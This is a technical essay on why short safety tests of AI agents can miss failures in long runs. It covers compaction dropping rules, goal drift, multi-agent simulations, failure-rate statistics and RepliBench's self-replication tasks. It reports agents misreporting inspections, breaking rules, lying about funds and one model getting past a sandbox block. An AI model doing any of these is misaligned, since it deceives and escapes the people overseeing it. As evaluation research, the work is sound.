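To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to change only the limit. Few experiments do this, even for ordinary conversations. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), which studies whether longer conversations make models' answers less accurate, calls the evidence scant. For the safety of agents, the most direct comparison comes from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,072 invented workplace scenarios with simulated tools. A second model plays a user who presses the agent to overstep its authority and adapts to what the agent does. Each user message and the agent's response count as one turn. A judge model then labels the whole run safe or unsafe.

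In one scenario the agent handles building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but the original records show that a fire-safety check is still outstanding. In the first turn the agent looks up the records. In the second, after the user asks it not to reopen the whole review, it writes that it found no discrepancy. In the third it closes the permit as complete. If the test had been limited to one turn, the agent would have appeared careful.

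The main test allowed four turns. To check whether it missed later failures, Jia and colleagues reran 180 of the scenarios with a maximum of ten turns. Each pair of runs used the same model, instructions and judge. The reruns covered five models.

| Kind of scenario | Pairs | Unsafe with 4 turns | Unsafe with 10 turns | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 78 (43.3%) | 89 (49.4%) | 0.035 |
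| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 28 (80.0%) | 0.031 |
| Objective drift | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 22 (62.9%) | 1.000 |
| The other 14 kinds | 110 | 34 (30.9%) | 39 (35.5%) | not reported |

"Long-horizon instability" covers tasks in which small errors build up over many steps and the agent skips the checks that would catch them. "Objective drift" covers tasks in which the user gradually talks the agent into a different goal. Extra turns may have made no difference to drift because agents often give in immediately. In one example from Jia and colleagues, an agent that has to recommend cheap headsets switches to a premium brand in the first turn.

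The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same outcome twice and measures whether the rest changed mostly in one direction. For long-horizon instability, the p-value of 0.031 would result from six pairs changing and all six becoming unsafe, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. For all 180 scenarios, the totals and the p-value are consistent with 17 pairs becoming unsafe and 6 becoming safe. That leaves 11 pairs that became unsafe and 6 that became safe outside long-horizon instability, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. The overall increase is significant largely because of the long-horizon instability scenarios, which Jia and colleagues deliberately sampled more heavily because they expected them to be sensitive to length.

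Six pairs went from unsafe to safe under the longer limit. The label applies to the whole run, so a run that is unsafe by the fourth turn should stay unsafe however long it continues. The longer runs must therefore have been new attempts, not continuations of the shorter ones, and some of the difference between the two limits is ordinary variation between attempts. The judge's labels are also noisy. In a separate check of 160 four-turn runs, they matched those of individual human annotators in 78 per cent of comparisons, about as often as the annotators matched each other.

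Agents given more turns also faced more pressure, because the simulated user urged them to continue whenever they paused. An agent with ten turns faced up to ten rounds of persuasion. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of safety in long conversations with models that also read images, likewise describes later turns as combining a longer history with a stronger attack. The result is therefore evidence about agents with an insistent user, but much weaker evidence about a maintenance agent that runs overnight without user messages.

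A separate analysis by Jia and colleagues seems to point the other way. They examined 170 unsafe runs in detail and found that the first unsafe step came within the first two turns in 93 of them, or 55 per cent. They conclude that more than half of these failures emerged before extended interaction. But the runs could last only four turns, so the analysis could not detect later failures, and an even spread over four turns would also put half of the failures in the first two. The analysis shows that short runs catch many failures, but it cannot establish that few occur later.

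The timing also varied between models. The first unsafe step came within two turns in 9 of 10 analysed failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of 10 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a later model from the same family, and in 4 of 20 for GLM-5.1, one of the safer models in the test. If better models fail later, tests with a fixed limit of a few turns will catch fewer of their failures with each generation. The sample is too small to establish that better models do fail later, and it seems to include different kinds of scenario for different models.

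### Instructions lost along the way

An agent can obey a rule for hours and then break it because context compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, has dropped the rule from the text the agent reads. According to *Slipstream* (2026), a study of how to check these summaries, compaction is now a routine part of long runs, and agent software often triggers it well before the context window is full.

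In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how compacting an agent's history affects whether it obeys earlier rules. Each run begins with a rule, for example that the agent must never send email outside the company. A series of harmless tasks follows, the software compacts the history into a summary, and the user then asks for something that breaks the rule. Chen tried nine such rules on seven models, three times each. When the rule was still in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs, and two of them did so in 59 per cent. On the five models for which a judge checked whether the summary had kept the rule, agents broke it in none of the runs where it survived and in 38 per cent of those where it was missing.

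The experiment also separates the effect of losing a rule from the effect of the text's length. The model GLM-5.1 never broke a rule when it could read the full history of about 5,900 tokens. It broke one 60 per cent of the time when it read a summary that left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. But 5,900 tokens is far less than the 130,000 at which compaction began in AISI's tests of large budgets. OpenAI's remark about memory in long runs suggests that agents may also overlook rules that are still in a much longer text.

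Violations rose most for company-specific rules such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points after compaction, compared with 6 points for prohibitions that models tend to respect without being told, such as the one against disclosing a customer's social security number. An instruction to leave the payroll server alone would also count as company-specific, because nothing in a model's training would lead it to avoid that particular machine. In a smaller comparison, violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user, but did not rise when it was in the system message, a standing instruction that the software does not compact. An evaluator who puts every rule in the system message will therefore miss this failure if the company's staff give their instructions in conversation.

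*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern. Agents never crossed a set boundary when they had the full text or a summary that kept the constraints, but they did in 87 per cent of runs where the summary omitted them. The experiment used four areas of work already known to produce many violations and removed the constraints on purpose, so the 87 per cent does not estimate how often this happens in use. Chen's 30 per cent has a similar weakness because the summaries were deliberately short. When Chen cut the maximum length from 300 words to 15, the violation rate rose from 7 to 28 per cent.

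A real 24-hour run may go through compaction many times. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had instructions to keep the safety rules whenever it compressed the text, but only 53 per cent of the rules remained after the first round and 10 per cent after the fifth. A test that includes one compaction may therefore greatly understate the risk in a job that includes five.

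Capability tests are unlikely to reveal the problem, because an agent may complete its task as well as before even after compaction has removed its instructions about what not to touch. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing compaction barely changed the task scores of models able to read a million tokens at once. In records of real programming sessions, however, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

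This kind of failure depends on the number and quality of the summaries, and only indirectly on the length of the run. So an evaluator can test for it in a short run by forcing several compactions early, provided that the software writes the summaries exactly as it would in real use. This matters because the model that writes the summaries can affect the outcome more than the model that acts on them. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's.

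### Mistakes and possessions carried forward

Over a long run, an agent also accumulates a history of its own actions and whatever it has acquired through them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied how both affect its behaviour. Their agent managed a simulated share portfolio with the goal of minimising carbon emissions. They told it to pursue profit first and return to the emissions goal once the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers then observed ten more steps.

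One of their two scores for goal drift compares the agent's purchases with those in a baseline run, which starts with no history and no shares:

drift through action = share of budget invested in line with the goal (baseline) − the same share (test)

If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission companies in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, the score is 0.2. The other score, drift through inaction, measures how much of the portfolio is still in the profitable, polluting shares from the first phase, again relative to the baseline.

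All four models drifted more after longer first phases, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and drifted slightly through inaction only in the hardest conditions. The agents were generally worse at selling what they already held than at buying the right shares. The maintenance agent could similarly fail to give up temporary access to an account, receiving it in its third hour and still having it in the twentieth.

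Arike and colleagues then tested whether length alone caused the drift. They replaced the first phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower, with one exception, so distance from the original instruction explains little of it. In another variant, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own with meaningless sentences, and drift grew with the number of these. They attribute this to agents increasingly continuing patterns in their own record. They call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

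Newer models drift much less in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any of the recent models they tested, even when messages urged the agent towards the other goal. They then gave these models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept consistently to the assigned goal.

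The length of the inherited record also mattered. In a version with a temporary goal, two models consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps when the first phase had lasted 16 steps. When it had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. The others typically invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares. Some of the apparent drift may be confusion about the instructions, since GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to its goal only after Menon and colleagues had stated that the budget included shares it already held.

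*History Anchors* (2026) tests a more extreme form of inheritance by giving models a record of unsafe earlier behaviour and having them choose one of four next actions in each of 100 scenarios. Adding one sentence that asked the model to stay consistent with that record raised GPT-5.5's share of unsafe choices by 96 percentage points. The increase was 3 points for the small GPT-5.4 nano, so the strongest models are not always the safest here. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe action 76 per cent of the time even without the added sentence.

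These experiments can study a late failure in a short run because each begins with a record of things that have already gone wrong. They measure how an agent behaves after that, but they cannot show how often it would get into that position by itself. In the share-trading simulation, the newer models almost never got into that position within 30 steps, but this is weak evidence that they would avoid it in a job of several thousand steps. Arike and colleagues also advised against using their simulation to compare future models because it was too simple.

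### Other agents as an influence

If the company runs several agents at once, each may respond to what the others do, and the effects may take days to appear. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for voting, sending messages and paying each other, and had to maintain their energy to survive. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception. In four towns all ten agents used the same model, and in the fifth they used a mixture. The table gives thefts, assaults and acts of arson per 100 actions.

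| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations in its own town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the other agents around it, and that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of a single model. Grok's violation rate in the mixed town was about a tenth of the rate in its own town. But its own town died out within four days, so the comparison is between a brief collapse and a longer, calmer period. The evidence that other agents made a well-behaved model behave worse is even weaker. It consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two agents that used Claude.

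Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that events followed the same general course each time, but the published numbers come from one representative run per town. They therefore present their observations as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models.

The experiment also didn't include short runs for comparison, so it can't establish that the violations needed 15 days. The curves suggest that many did not. In the Gemini town, violations accumulated at a nearly constant rate throughout, as one would expect if a longer run simply gave the agents more occasions to commit them. The towns had clearly diverged within the first week. Violations in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues take as a possible sign of restraint among the agents. But seven of the town's ten agents died during the run, which alone would reduce the number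 of violations.

The GPT-5-mini town is a better argument for long runs. Its agents committed few violations and would have looked harmless in a test of an hour or two, but they never voted, hardly coordinated, and ran out of energy well before the fifteenth day. This was a failure of ability rather than inclination, but an agent that slowly fills a disk or uses up a shared budget can do real damage without breaking a rule.

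Evaluators can also miss misconduct because of what they measure. The Claude town had no thefts, assaults or arson, but it had 18 confirmed cases, more than any other town, in which an agent claimed to have no money left and asked others for help while its account still held some. The researchers found these cases by checking messages against payment records. An evaluator who counted only uses of forbidden tools would have missed them in a run of any length.

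### Which failures need a long run

Short runs are good at catching an agent that misunderstands its authority. In six of the 170 failures that Jia and colleagues analysed, the agent took a decision reserved for a human, and in all six it went wrong within the first two turns. If the maintenance agent regards any password it finds as permission to log in, it will probably log in the first time it finds one. So the evaluator can leave a password where the agent will see it in the first ten minutes, and repeat the test a hundred times.

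A short run that starts from a suitable record can also test whether the agent still obeys after several compactions, or whether it gives up access it no longer needs. Where possible, the record should come from the same agent and software, since an agent may treat its own history differently from another model's. In another experiment by Menon and colleagues, two models pursued one goal for 15 steps and then consistently failed to adopt a new one, even though the system message had changed.

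Long runs are necessary when a failure takes hours of work, as the breach of OpenAI's sandbox did, or when a resource is used up slowly. They are also the only way to discover unforeseen combinations of errors, leftover access and other agents' actions. OpenAI can now start a test at the point where the sandbox blocks the upload, but it knew to write that test only because a model had spent an hour getting past the block.

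## What a clean result from short runs supports

If the evaluator spends the 1,200 agent-hours on 600 two-hour runs, the maintenance agent may never use someone else's account. The company wants to know how likely the agent is to do so in a 24-hour job. With that clean record, the upper limit on the risk could be 2 per cent or 51 per cent, depending on how the hazard changes after the second hour.

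### The rule of three

If each run goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The upper bound on the risk per run is 3 divided by the number of clean runs, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The bound is 0.5 per cent after 600 clean runs and 6 per cent after 50, or 5.8 per cent by the exact formula. If the true risk were above the bound, the test would have produced a failure at least 95 times in 100. The probability that the risk is below the bound also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

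The warning that zero events do not mean zero risk comes from medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The n in the formula counts independent runs, but published results often count something else. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or nearly zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's result covers repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's result counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and the report on Google's Gemini allows between 5 and 30 attempts per task. A "0%" reported without the underlying count may also be a few cases rounded down to zero.

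The 600 runs may have the same weakness. If they consist of 20 runs in each of 30 scenarios, and the agent either always or never misbehaves in a given scenario, the evaluator effectively has 30 observations, which give a bound of about 10 per cent.

Even an upper bound of 5.8 per cent per job is weak assurance. At that rate, a company that runs one job a day would see about 21 incidents a year. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean 24-hour runs, or 72,000 agent-hours, which is 60 times the evaluator's budget. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that once harm is rare enough relative to the number of trials an evaluator can run, a clean result is no longer informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

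However, the rate of harm depends on what the evaluator counts, and counting borderline cases raises it. The evaluator of the maintenance agent could count every search for another user's password as well as every login with one. Searches are presumably more common than logins, so 600 runs are more likely to include one. The evaluator can then use a second set of runs, in which the agent already has the password, to measure how often a search ends in a login.

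### Stretching two hours to 24

The simplest way to estimate the risk of a 24-hour job from two-hour runs is to assume a constant hazard of λ per hour. The chance of no failure in T hours is then exp(−λT), because every short interval multiplies that chance by the same number slightly below one. The 600 two-hour runs total 1,200 hours, so the chance of a clean record is exp(−1,200λ), which is 5 per cent when λ is 0.0025 per hour. That value is the 95 per cent upper bound on the hazard after a clean record. At that bound, λT over 24 hours is 0.06, and the risk of a failure is 1 − exp(−0.06), or 5.8 per cent. Fifty clean runs of 24 hours would give the same bound, since they also total 1,200 hours, but the short runs finish sooner.

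The Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out, lets the hazard change with time. In this example its cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up from the start of the run to hour t, is

H(t) = 0.06 × (t/24)^k

and the risk by hour t is 1 − exp(−H(t)). The 0.06 keeps the risk for a whole job at 5.8 per cent. The shape k determines when the risk arrives. If k is 1 the hazard is constant, if k is 2 it rises in proportion to time, and if k is 0.5 it starts high and falls. For a two-hour run with a shape of 2, H is 0.06 × (1/12)², or about 0.0004. The 600 runs then produce 0.25 failures on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22 per cent.

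The table gives the expected number of failures, and the chance of seeing at least one, for three ways of spending 1,200 agent-hours.

| Hazard | 600 runs of 2 hours | 100 runs of 12 hours | 50 runs of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) |
| Rising (k = 2) | 0.25 (22%) | 1.5 (78%) | 3 (95%) |
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 10 (over 99.9%) | 4 (99%) | 3 (95%) |
| Zero until hour 6, then constant | 0 (0%) | 2 (86%) | 3 (95%) |

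Short runs are the better test if the hazard falls, since they yield more than three times as many failures for the same money, but if it rises they miss a risk of this size nearly four times in five. By the same arithmetic, a clean record from 600 two-hour runs supports a ceiling on the risk over the whole job of 1.7 per cent if the hazard falls (with a shape of 0.5), 5.8 per cent if it is constant and 51 per cent if it rises (with a shape of 2). If trouble can start only after hour 6, these runs support no ceiling. A clean record from 50 runs of 24 hours supports a ceiling of 5.8 per cent whatever the shape, because each run covers the whole job.

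A hazard can rise even if the agent's inclinations never change, simply because the harmful act takes more than one step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives approximations for a rare act of m steps, where each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p and the agent makes B attempts in all:

- If a failure sends the agent back to the start, the risk is about B × pᵐ.
- If the agent keeps every step it has completed, the risk is about (B × p)ᵐ / m!

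If setbacks wipe out the agent's progress, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk, as with a constant hazard. If the agent keeps its progress and needs two steps, doubling the number of attempts quadruples the risk, which corresponds to a Weibull shape of 2. A password that the maintenance agent finds in hour 3 will probably still work in hour 20, but in two-hour runs the agent starts afresh each time.

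Whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure matters even in a small test. If a test records ten failed runs at each of four milestones, and every failure erases all progress, these 40 failures support the claim, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that the risk is at most 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

It may also be better to count opportunities to break a rule than hours. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) does this. If each opportunity carries a risk of at least ε, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the maintenance agent meets one locked account in its first two hours but 40 in a full day, because backups run at night. The 600 short runs then contain 600 opportunities, which equals 15 full jobs, although they contain the hours of 50. If the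 risk per opportunity is constant, a clean record bounds the risk per job at 18 per cent instead of 5.8. The evaluator can correct for this by putting more locked accounts into the short runs, but must first count how many a real job contains.

### Runs that stop at different times

When some runs fail and others stop early, the evaluator needs a way to combine their results. In this invented example, the evaluator randomly assigned each of eight runs a limit of 6, 12 or 24 hours.

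| Run | Limit (hours) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Misused an account at hour 4 |
| 2 | 6 | Reached the limit, no misuse |
| 3 | 6 | Reached the limit, no misuse |
| 4 | 12 | Misused an account at hour 10 |
| 5 | 12 | Reached the limit, no misuse |
| 6 | 24 | Misused an account at hour 18 |
| 7 | 24 | Reached the limit, no misuse |
| 8 | 24 | Reached the limit, no misuse |

Three of the eight runs contain misuse, but 3/8, or 38 per cent, is too low an estimate for a 24-hour job because it counts runs 2, 3 and 5 as if they would have stayed clean all day. Dropping those three runs gives 3/5, or 60 per cent, which is too high because it removes the clean runs with short limits but keeps runs 1 and 4, which had the same limits, only because they failed. Scoring runs 2, 3 and 5 as failures, as Inspect normally does in a capability test, gives 6/8, or 75 per cent.

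A Kaplan–Meier curve, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, counts each run for as long as it lasted. At each point where a misuse occurred, the evaluator multiplies the estimated chance of getting that far without misuse by the fraction of runs still under way that had none at that point.

| Hour | Runs under way | Runs with misuse at that hour | Estimated share still clean |
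|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 87.5% × 4/5 = 70% |
| 18 | 3 | 1 | 70% × 2/3 = 47% |

The estimated risk for a 24-hour job is therefore 53 per cent. Runs 2 and 3 count among the eight at hour 4 but no longer affect the estimate after hour 6.

The curve ends at hour 24 because no run went further. If every run had stopped at hour 6, the curve would have ended there at 87.5 per cent and would not have shown the misuse at hours 10 and 18. Extending it flat to hour 24 would mean assuming that the hazard drops to zero once observation stops. For the 600 clean two-hour runs, the curve is a flat line at 100 per cent that ends at hour 2. The right-hand end of a curve also tends to rest on few runs. Here, one event among three runs produced the last drop of 23 points.

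The method assumes that a run's limit does not depend on how the run is going. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) therefore requires evaluators to fix the limit in advance, as part of the test design. A token limit can violate this condition if the evaluator plots the results against hours. An agent that keeps trying to get past an obstacle may use up its tokens early. The limit would then cut off the most persistent runs first and make the agent look safer than it is. Plotting the results against tokens avoids the problem.

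Finishing a job is different from reaching a limit, because an agent that has finished can no longer misuse an account in that run. Bouke therefore distinguishes several competing ways a run can end: the agent completes the task, stops safely by declaring it infeasible or referring it to a human, or escapes its permitted scope. A halt by a monitor is another. Only a run that reaches its limit counts as censored. If run 5 had ended at hour 12 because the agent had finished, the risk for a 24-hour job would be 47.5 per cent rather than 53. The Aalen–Johansen estimator handles this case by treating completed runs as no longer at risk, instead of assuming that they would have continued like the rest.

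With constant chances per attempt, Bouke's model gives the probability of an escape within K attempts as

(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

where e is the chance of an escape at each attempt and h is the chance that the run ends in any way. Suppose that an agent is as likely to finish as to escape. If both chances are 1 per cent per attempt, it escapes within ten attempts 9 per cent of the time. If both are 10 per cent, it does so 45 per cent of the time. With an unlimited number of attempts, the figure approaches 50 per cent in both cases, so a test with a small budget can make two agents look quite different although they would do equal harm in a long job.

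Few published evaluations record enough for this analysis. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failure. Only 20 recorded both safe stops and breaches of the agent's scope or instructions, and none reported everything needed to apply the model.

An evaluator who cannot do many long runs can continue a random sample of the truncated ones. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses a similar method to predict how many interactions an agent needs to complete a task. It weights each observation by one divided by its chance of being in the sample. If the evaluator continues 10 of 40 truncated runs and the agent misuses an account in one of them, that run counts as four. This works for unsafe acts as well as for success, provided that every truncated run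 has some chance of selection.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) presents Kaplan–Meier curves for agents from 84,540 runs of a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, the agent could claim a small reward or hold out for a larger one. About 6 per cent of agents claimed the small reward at the outset and about 18 per cent had done so by the end, so the hazard was much higher at the start.

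Claiming the reward early is harmless. The fall in the hazard may also be weak evidence about any single agent, because the runs came from eight models, some far more prone to early claims than others. Once the runs from those models have ended, most of the remaining runs come from models less prone to early claims, so the overall hazard falls even if no model becomes less likely to claim early.

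### Does the hazard of failing a task rise or fall?

A dispute over METR's time-horizon data involves a similar ambiguity. It concerns task failures rather than unsafe acts, and the data measure time in the minutes a skilled person would need. But a safety evaluator could easily make the statistical mistake at the centre of the dispute.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, which gives every agent a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The model predicts that the task length an agent can complete 80 per cent of the time is 0.32 times the length it can complete 50 per cent of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated these lengths at 15 minutes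 and 59 minutes respectively, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover badly from failing any one of them.

Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. Ord added that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and that the Weibull gives a horizon at 99 per cent success only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. The data were not enough to show which curve was right, so estimates of very reliable performance depend heavily on the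 choice of curve.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a horizon curve cannot show a falling hazard, because each point on it comes from different tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1 per human-hour and the other half a constant hazard of 0.1. The agent would complete 64 per cent of one-hour tasks, 48 per cent of two-hour tasks and 34 per cent of four-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant hazard, a success rate of 64 per cent at one hour would imply 40 per cent at two hours and 16 per cent at four. The success rate for the mixed tasks declines more slowly, as it would if the hazard were falling, even though the hazard is constant within every task. This happens because the successes at four hours come almost entirely from the tasks with the lower hazard.

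Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that falling, constant and rising hazards within tasks can all produce exactly the same horizon curve if its slope is shallow enough, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

Running the same task twice does help, because both runs face the same difficulty. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as completing a two-hour task once. In the mixed example, each happens 48 per cent of the time. If the hazard rises within a task, doubling the task's length adds more danger than repeating it, so two successes are as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long (1.4 times as long for a Weibull shape of 2). If the hazard falls, the matching task is more than twice as long.

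Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches so that a fault affecting a whole batch could not create false agreement between runs. The newer release gives weaker support for a rising hazard. Only five leading models had enough runs in different batches, and the result held for three of them. When Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people, it held for none of the ten leading models.

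These results rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. They assume that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. They also assume that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, but METR never observed the same task at two lengths. An apparent rise in the hazard could mean that an agent's errors build up, or that tasks which take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents. Zhao concludes that deciding between these explanations requires testing the same task at several lengths.

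A safety evaluator therefore has no good reason to take a shape of 0.6, or any other value, from this debate. The hazard of failing a task and the hazard of an unsafe act can move in opposite directions. In OpenAI's sandbox incident, the persistence that made the model less likely to fail at its task also made a breach more likely. The lesson about mixed tasks is still useful for evaluating the maintenance agent. The evaluator can run each scenario several times and compare early and late misuse within each scenario before pooling the results.

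### More samples are not longer runs

A clean record is more informative if the evaluator measures how close the agent came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for single queries. The method estimates each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced only harmless answers in the test may still have a probability of one in a thousand. The method converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is. The points usually lie close to a straight line, and extending it from the worst query in 1,000 gives a forecast for the worst in 100,000.

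The forecasts were fairly accurate when the future queries were of the same kind as those used to make them. In 86 per cent of cases, forecasts from 900 queries about making dangerous substances came within a factor of ten of the highest risk among 90,000 queries. Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two given answers may differ from what it does in an open-ended situation.

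The method fails if the test lacks a rare kind of query that turns up in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, with an offensive first word as the unwanted behaviour. It underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. They propose training a model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. Such forecasts are still needed when developers simulate real use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulations of how people use its models lose resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

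For the maintenance agent, a forecast of this kind would extend the evidence to more short runs, when the evaluator needs evidence about longer ones. Jones and colleagues go from 1,000 queries to 100,000 of the same sort, but the agent's situation changes between hour 2 and hour 20. By then it has a long record of its own actions, perhaps several compactions behind it and a password it picked up along the way. No two-hour run that starts afresh contains that situation, however many the evaluator adds. A million clean runs would bound the risk of a two-hour run at three in a million, but the risk after hour 6 would be as uncertain as it was after 600 runs.

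The method could be useful if its inputs came from late in long runs. The evaluator could save the agent's complete state at hour 20 of each run, sample its next action many times from each saved state, and extrapolate to the worst state in several thousand. But 1,200 agent-hours would produce at most 60 such states, even if none of those hours went to sampling. The forecast would also cover only what the agent does in a single action, so it would miss a breach that takes an hour of work.

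## Limiting tools, network access and targets

The systems an agent can reach determine which kinds of harm a test can reveal and who gets hurt if something goes wrong. For example, if the test environment contains no account that the maintenance agent could misuse, no run will show account misuse, and no statistical method can make up for that. The table lists five options, from the most closed to the most open.

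| Scope | What it can show | What it rules out | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools that return invented results | Whether the agent takes a harmful action when it has the chance | Anything that depends on how real software behaves | Almost none |
| Sealed environment with real software | Whether the agent can break into or misuse real programs | Tools, information and people outside the machine | Low, if the seal holds |
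| Replica of a network | Whether it can link many steps across several machines | Real staff and the clutter of a working company | Low, if the seal holds |
| Filtered internet, through a proxy or a stored copy | How it uses public tools and information | Whatever the filter blocks | Moderate, since filters have gaps |
| Live internet | What it does with everything a real attacker or employee could reach | A clean restart, because later runs can find what earlier ones left online | High |

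Simulated tools suit propensity tests, but they mostly reveal harms the evaluator has already thought of, because someone has to provide every response the tools give. For example, the evaluator could build a simulated login tool to see whether the maintenance agent enters a stranger's password. If the agent were instead inclined to get the password through a flaw in the backup software, the test would not show it, because the simulation contains no backup software.

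Evaluators can mix these levels, for instance by combining real software with simulated email. They also decide whether to leave on classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous activity in their public products. Capability tests need realism most, but they commonly run without this protection because a blocked request would hide what the model can do.

### Testing a long threat in parts

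Some threats are too dangerous to test in full at any level. If an agent succeeded in a realistic test of copying itself onto computers beyond its developer's control, the test would cause the accident that evaluators wanted to warn about. Evaluators therefore split such threats into tasks they can test separately.

*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running there. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, and a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50 per cent in 15 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks and with setting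 up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

Whether the agent can retry greatly affects what such scores imply about the whole threat. A 50 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts corresponds to about a 6.7 per cent chance per attempt. If a threat has four parts of that difficulty and the agent gets ten attempts at each, its chance of completing all four is 1 in 16, as in the earlier example with four milestones. If the first failure stops the agent from continuing, perhaps because it alerts somebody, the chance is 0.067⁴, or about 1 in 50,000.

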